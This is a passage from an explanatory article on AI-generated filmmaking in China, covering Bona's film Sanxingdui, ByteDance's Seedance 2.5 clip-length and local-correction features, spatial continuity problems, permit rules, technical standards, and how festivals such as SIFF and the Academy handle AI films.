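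Ziniu News names three more AI features that Bona plans, at least two of them animated. Shi reports that the streaming company iQIYI wants more AI films longer than an hour, for cinemas as well as its own platform. Bona's chief executive, Jiang Defu, said that the company could reuse the ancient settings and that AI might supply expensive scenes in live-action films. China.org.cn's *China's first AI-made feature film seeks to offer audiences something original* (2026) reports that the producers don't intend to give up live action.

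### Longer clips and local corrections

The four pairs finished shortly before the tools improved substantially. ByteDance announced Seedance 2.5 in June and released it in early July. According to Hou Guangming, it raised the maximum clip length from 15 to 30 seconds and the number of reference files from 12 to 50. It could also change part of a picture without changing the rest. Other models were still limited to shorter clips in October. Kong gives a maximum of eight seconds for Google's Veo 3.1 and 15 for Kling and most other Chinese models.

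A 30-second clip might have been long enough for N.I.'s scene with three characters, which Wang Ze had to continue in a second clip using a line drawing. Going from 15-second to 30-second clips halves the minimum number needed for a seven-minute film, from 28 to 14. The actual gain is smaller, because most films cut to a new shot long before 30 seconds, and the faces and furniture still have to match after the cut.

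Local corrections could make more difference to the cost. If a shot has k requirements and the model meets each with probability p, generating whole clips until one is right takes 1/pᵏ attempts on average. If the creator can instead keep the first clip and repair its faults one at a time, the average is

N = 1 + k(1 − p)/p

because the first attempt leaves k(1 − p) requirements unmet, and each repair takes 1/p tries. With p at 0.8 and ten requirements, this means 3.5 generations instead of about nine. With fifteen requirements it means fewer than five instead of 28. The supervisor Zhang Chiyu's argument that a demanding director saves nothing with AI would then be much weaker.

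The formula assumes that a repair never damages anything else, but Tri-Head's pictures became blurrier with each correction. Hou's claim that 50 references guarantee consistent characters and places across many scenes is also too optimistic, because more pictures of a room still don't give the model a floor plan. Hou himself says that Chinese models trail the best foreign ones in continuous stories of over a minute and in complicated group scenes.

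#### Keeping a room in place

Yongpai's *电影工业迎AI“智变”* (2026) ("The film industry meets its AI transformation") reports from an industry event in Ningbo on 19 October, three months after Seedance 2.5 came out, that spatial continuity and the logic between shots were still among the weak points of AI filmmaking. A manager at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, compared AI filmmaking to a child who had just learned to walk, though the company sells these tools and had little reason to understate their progress.

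The makers of *神话事故* (roughly "Myth Accident"), an AI animation presented at the event, took the unusual step of employing an architect to keep the spaces logical. They also used hand-drawn mood pictures and a storyboard made by people. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *AI，正在重构电影生产逻辑* (2026) ("AI is restructuring how films are made") reports that the crew included dozens of people and 33 AI agents, which sorted out the plot, studied the visual style and passed on the director's spoken ideas as tasks. An architect would have helped Lightcone too. N.I. skipped the storyboard, but a crew of this size could hardly have done so.

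Another solution is to record a real space. A studio in Qingdao showed a 450-camera system for 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of small soft blobs, each with a position in space and time. Software can then show the scene from a new angle without guessing where objects are. The studio plans to use the system for previews, so that directors can try out camera positions before a shoot. Because it needs a real set, it removes one of the savings that attract people to AI.

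Pan Zhouyou, a producer of films based on Liu Cixin's novels, told the event that AI could cut the time needed to find a way to adapt a book from three to nine months to about two weeks. But his team hesitated to use it for final images, because the tools were improving so quickly that work done now might look outdated in two months. This hardly matters for a seven-minute short, but if a new model came out every two months, about twelve would have appeared during the two years of work on *Sanxingdui*. Shi reports that Bona improved the film's images again even after it had received its permit.

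### Permits and standards

China.org.cn describes the release of *Sanxingdui* as the point when regulators had established a review system for films made entirely with AI. But Quji said that the film had an animation permit and went through the usual review, with an added notice that all the pictures and some of the sound were AI-generated. The China Film Administration had already listed the project under animation in September 2025. Unless it has also written new rules, the regulator seems to have fitted AI films into an existing category. That is simple, but odd for a film that tries to look like live action.

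Technical standards developed more slowly. Gong Bo had said in June that China was preparing its own standards, but in August Hou was still asking for national ones on colour, bit depth (the number of brightness levels a file can store), separate picture layers and the mixing of real and generated footage. He names one existing document, *人工智能影像生成与应用技术要求* ("Technical requirements for generating and using AI images"). It is a group standard, which in China is voluntary and issued by an association.

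Hou's list covers much of what Zhang had found lacking in AI footage, especially the layers. A standard would let a cinema or post-production company reject files without them, which would give software makers a reason to supply them. But it wouldn't make existing models produce them or prevent every kind of rework. Hou reports that some projects generated pictures quickly but then spent longer on extra shots and colour correction, because the makers had left too much to the algorithm and simplified the story and visual style.

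### Other festivals and awards

A festival can ban AI films, require their makers to disclose how they used AI, give the films a separate competition, or study how people make them. SIFF tried a separate track in 2025, then chose to study how people make AI films in AI Backlot.

A complete ban is hard to apply now that AI is common in effects work. A strict ban would have excluded SIFF's own closing film in 2026, which used some AI in post-production. Hou proposes a narrower rule, that filmmakers use real actors for inner monologues, central emotional scenes and turning points, and says this is becoming a consensus. Read literally, his rule would exclude N.I.'s *愿力司* and any hand-drawn film with a central emotional scene. It makes more sense as advice for films that imitate live action, and *Sanxingdui* might have been better if Bona had followed it.

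The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, ruled in April 2025 that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". It asks voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. This means the Academy doesn't have to define an AI film. But a voter who sees only the finished work can't tell who wrote the story or chose the shots, which is the kind of information the pairs in Shanghai had to record.

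Beijing's separate AIGC competition continued in 2026, and Hou reports that *畲战*, by students at the Beijing Film Academy, won a prize there for outstanding work. A separate competition lets AI films compete with one another instead of with live-action films. Juries can also end up rewarding effects for their own sake, so Hou wants them to put the story first and treat effects as a bonus. He says entries generated with one click and without human performances mostly fail in the first round of AI competitions.

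According to Wu's comparison, leading international festivals such as Cannes and Berlin had begun by August 2025 to develop criteria for originality, transparency and creative agency, while the Chinese festivals were still exploring. This picture is more moderate than that of the doctoral student who watched AI Backlot, who had said that traditional festivals were all rejecting AI.

AI Backlot gave SIFF much better information about authorship than a label or a jury could, but it didn't produce a rule for the main competition. The method would also be hard to extend. SIFF could ask everyone who submits a film for a page about their use of AI, but it couldn't have a university observe thousands of filmmakers for a month.
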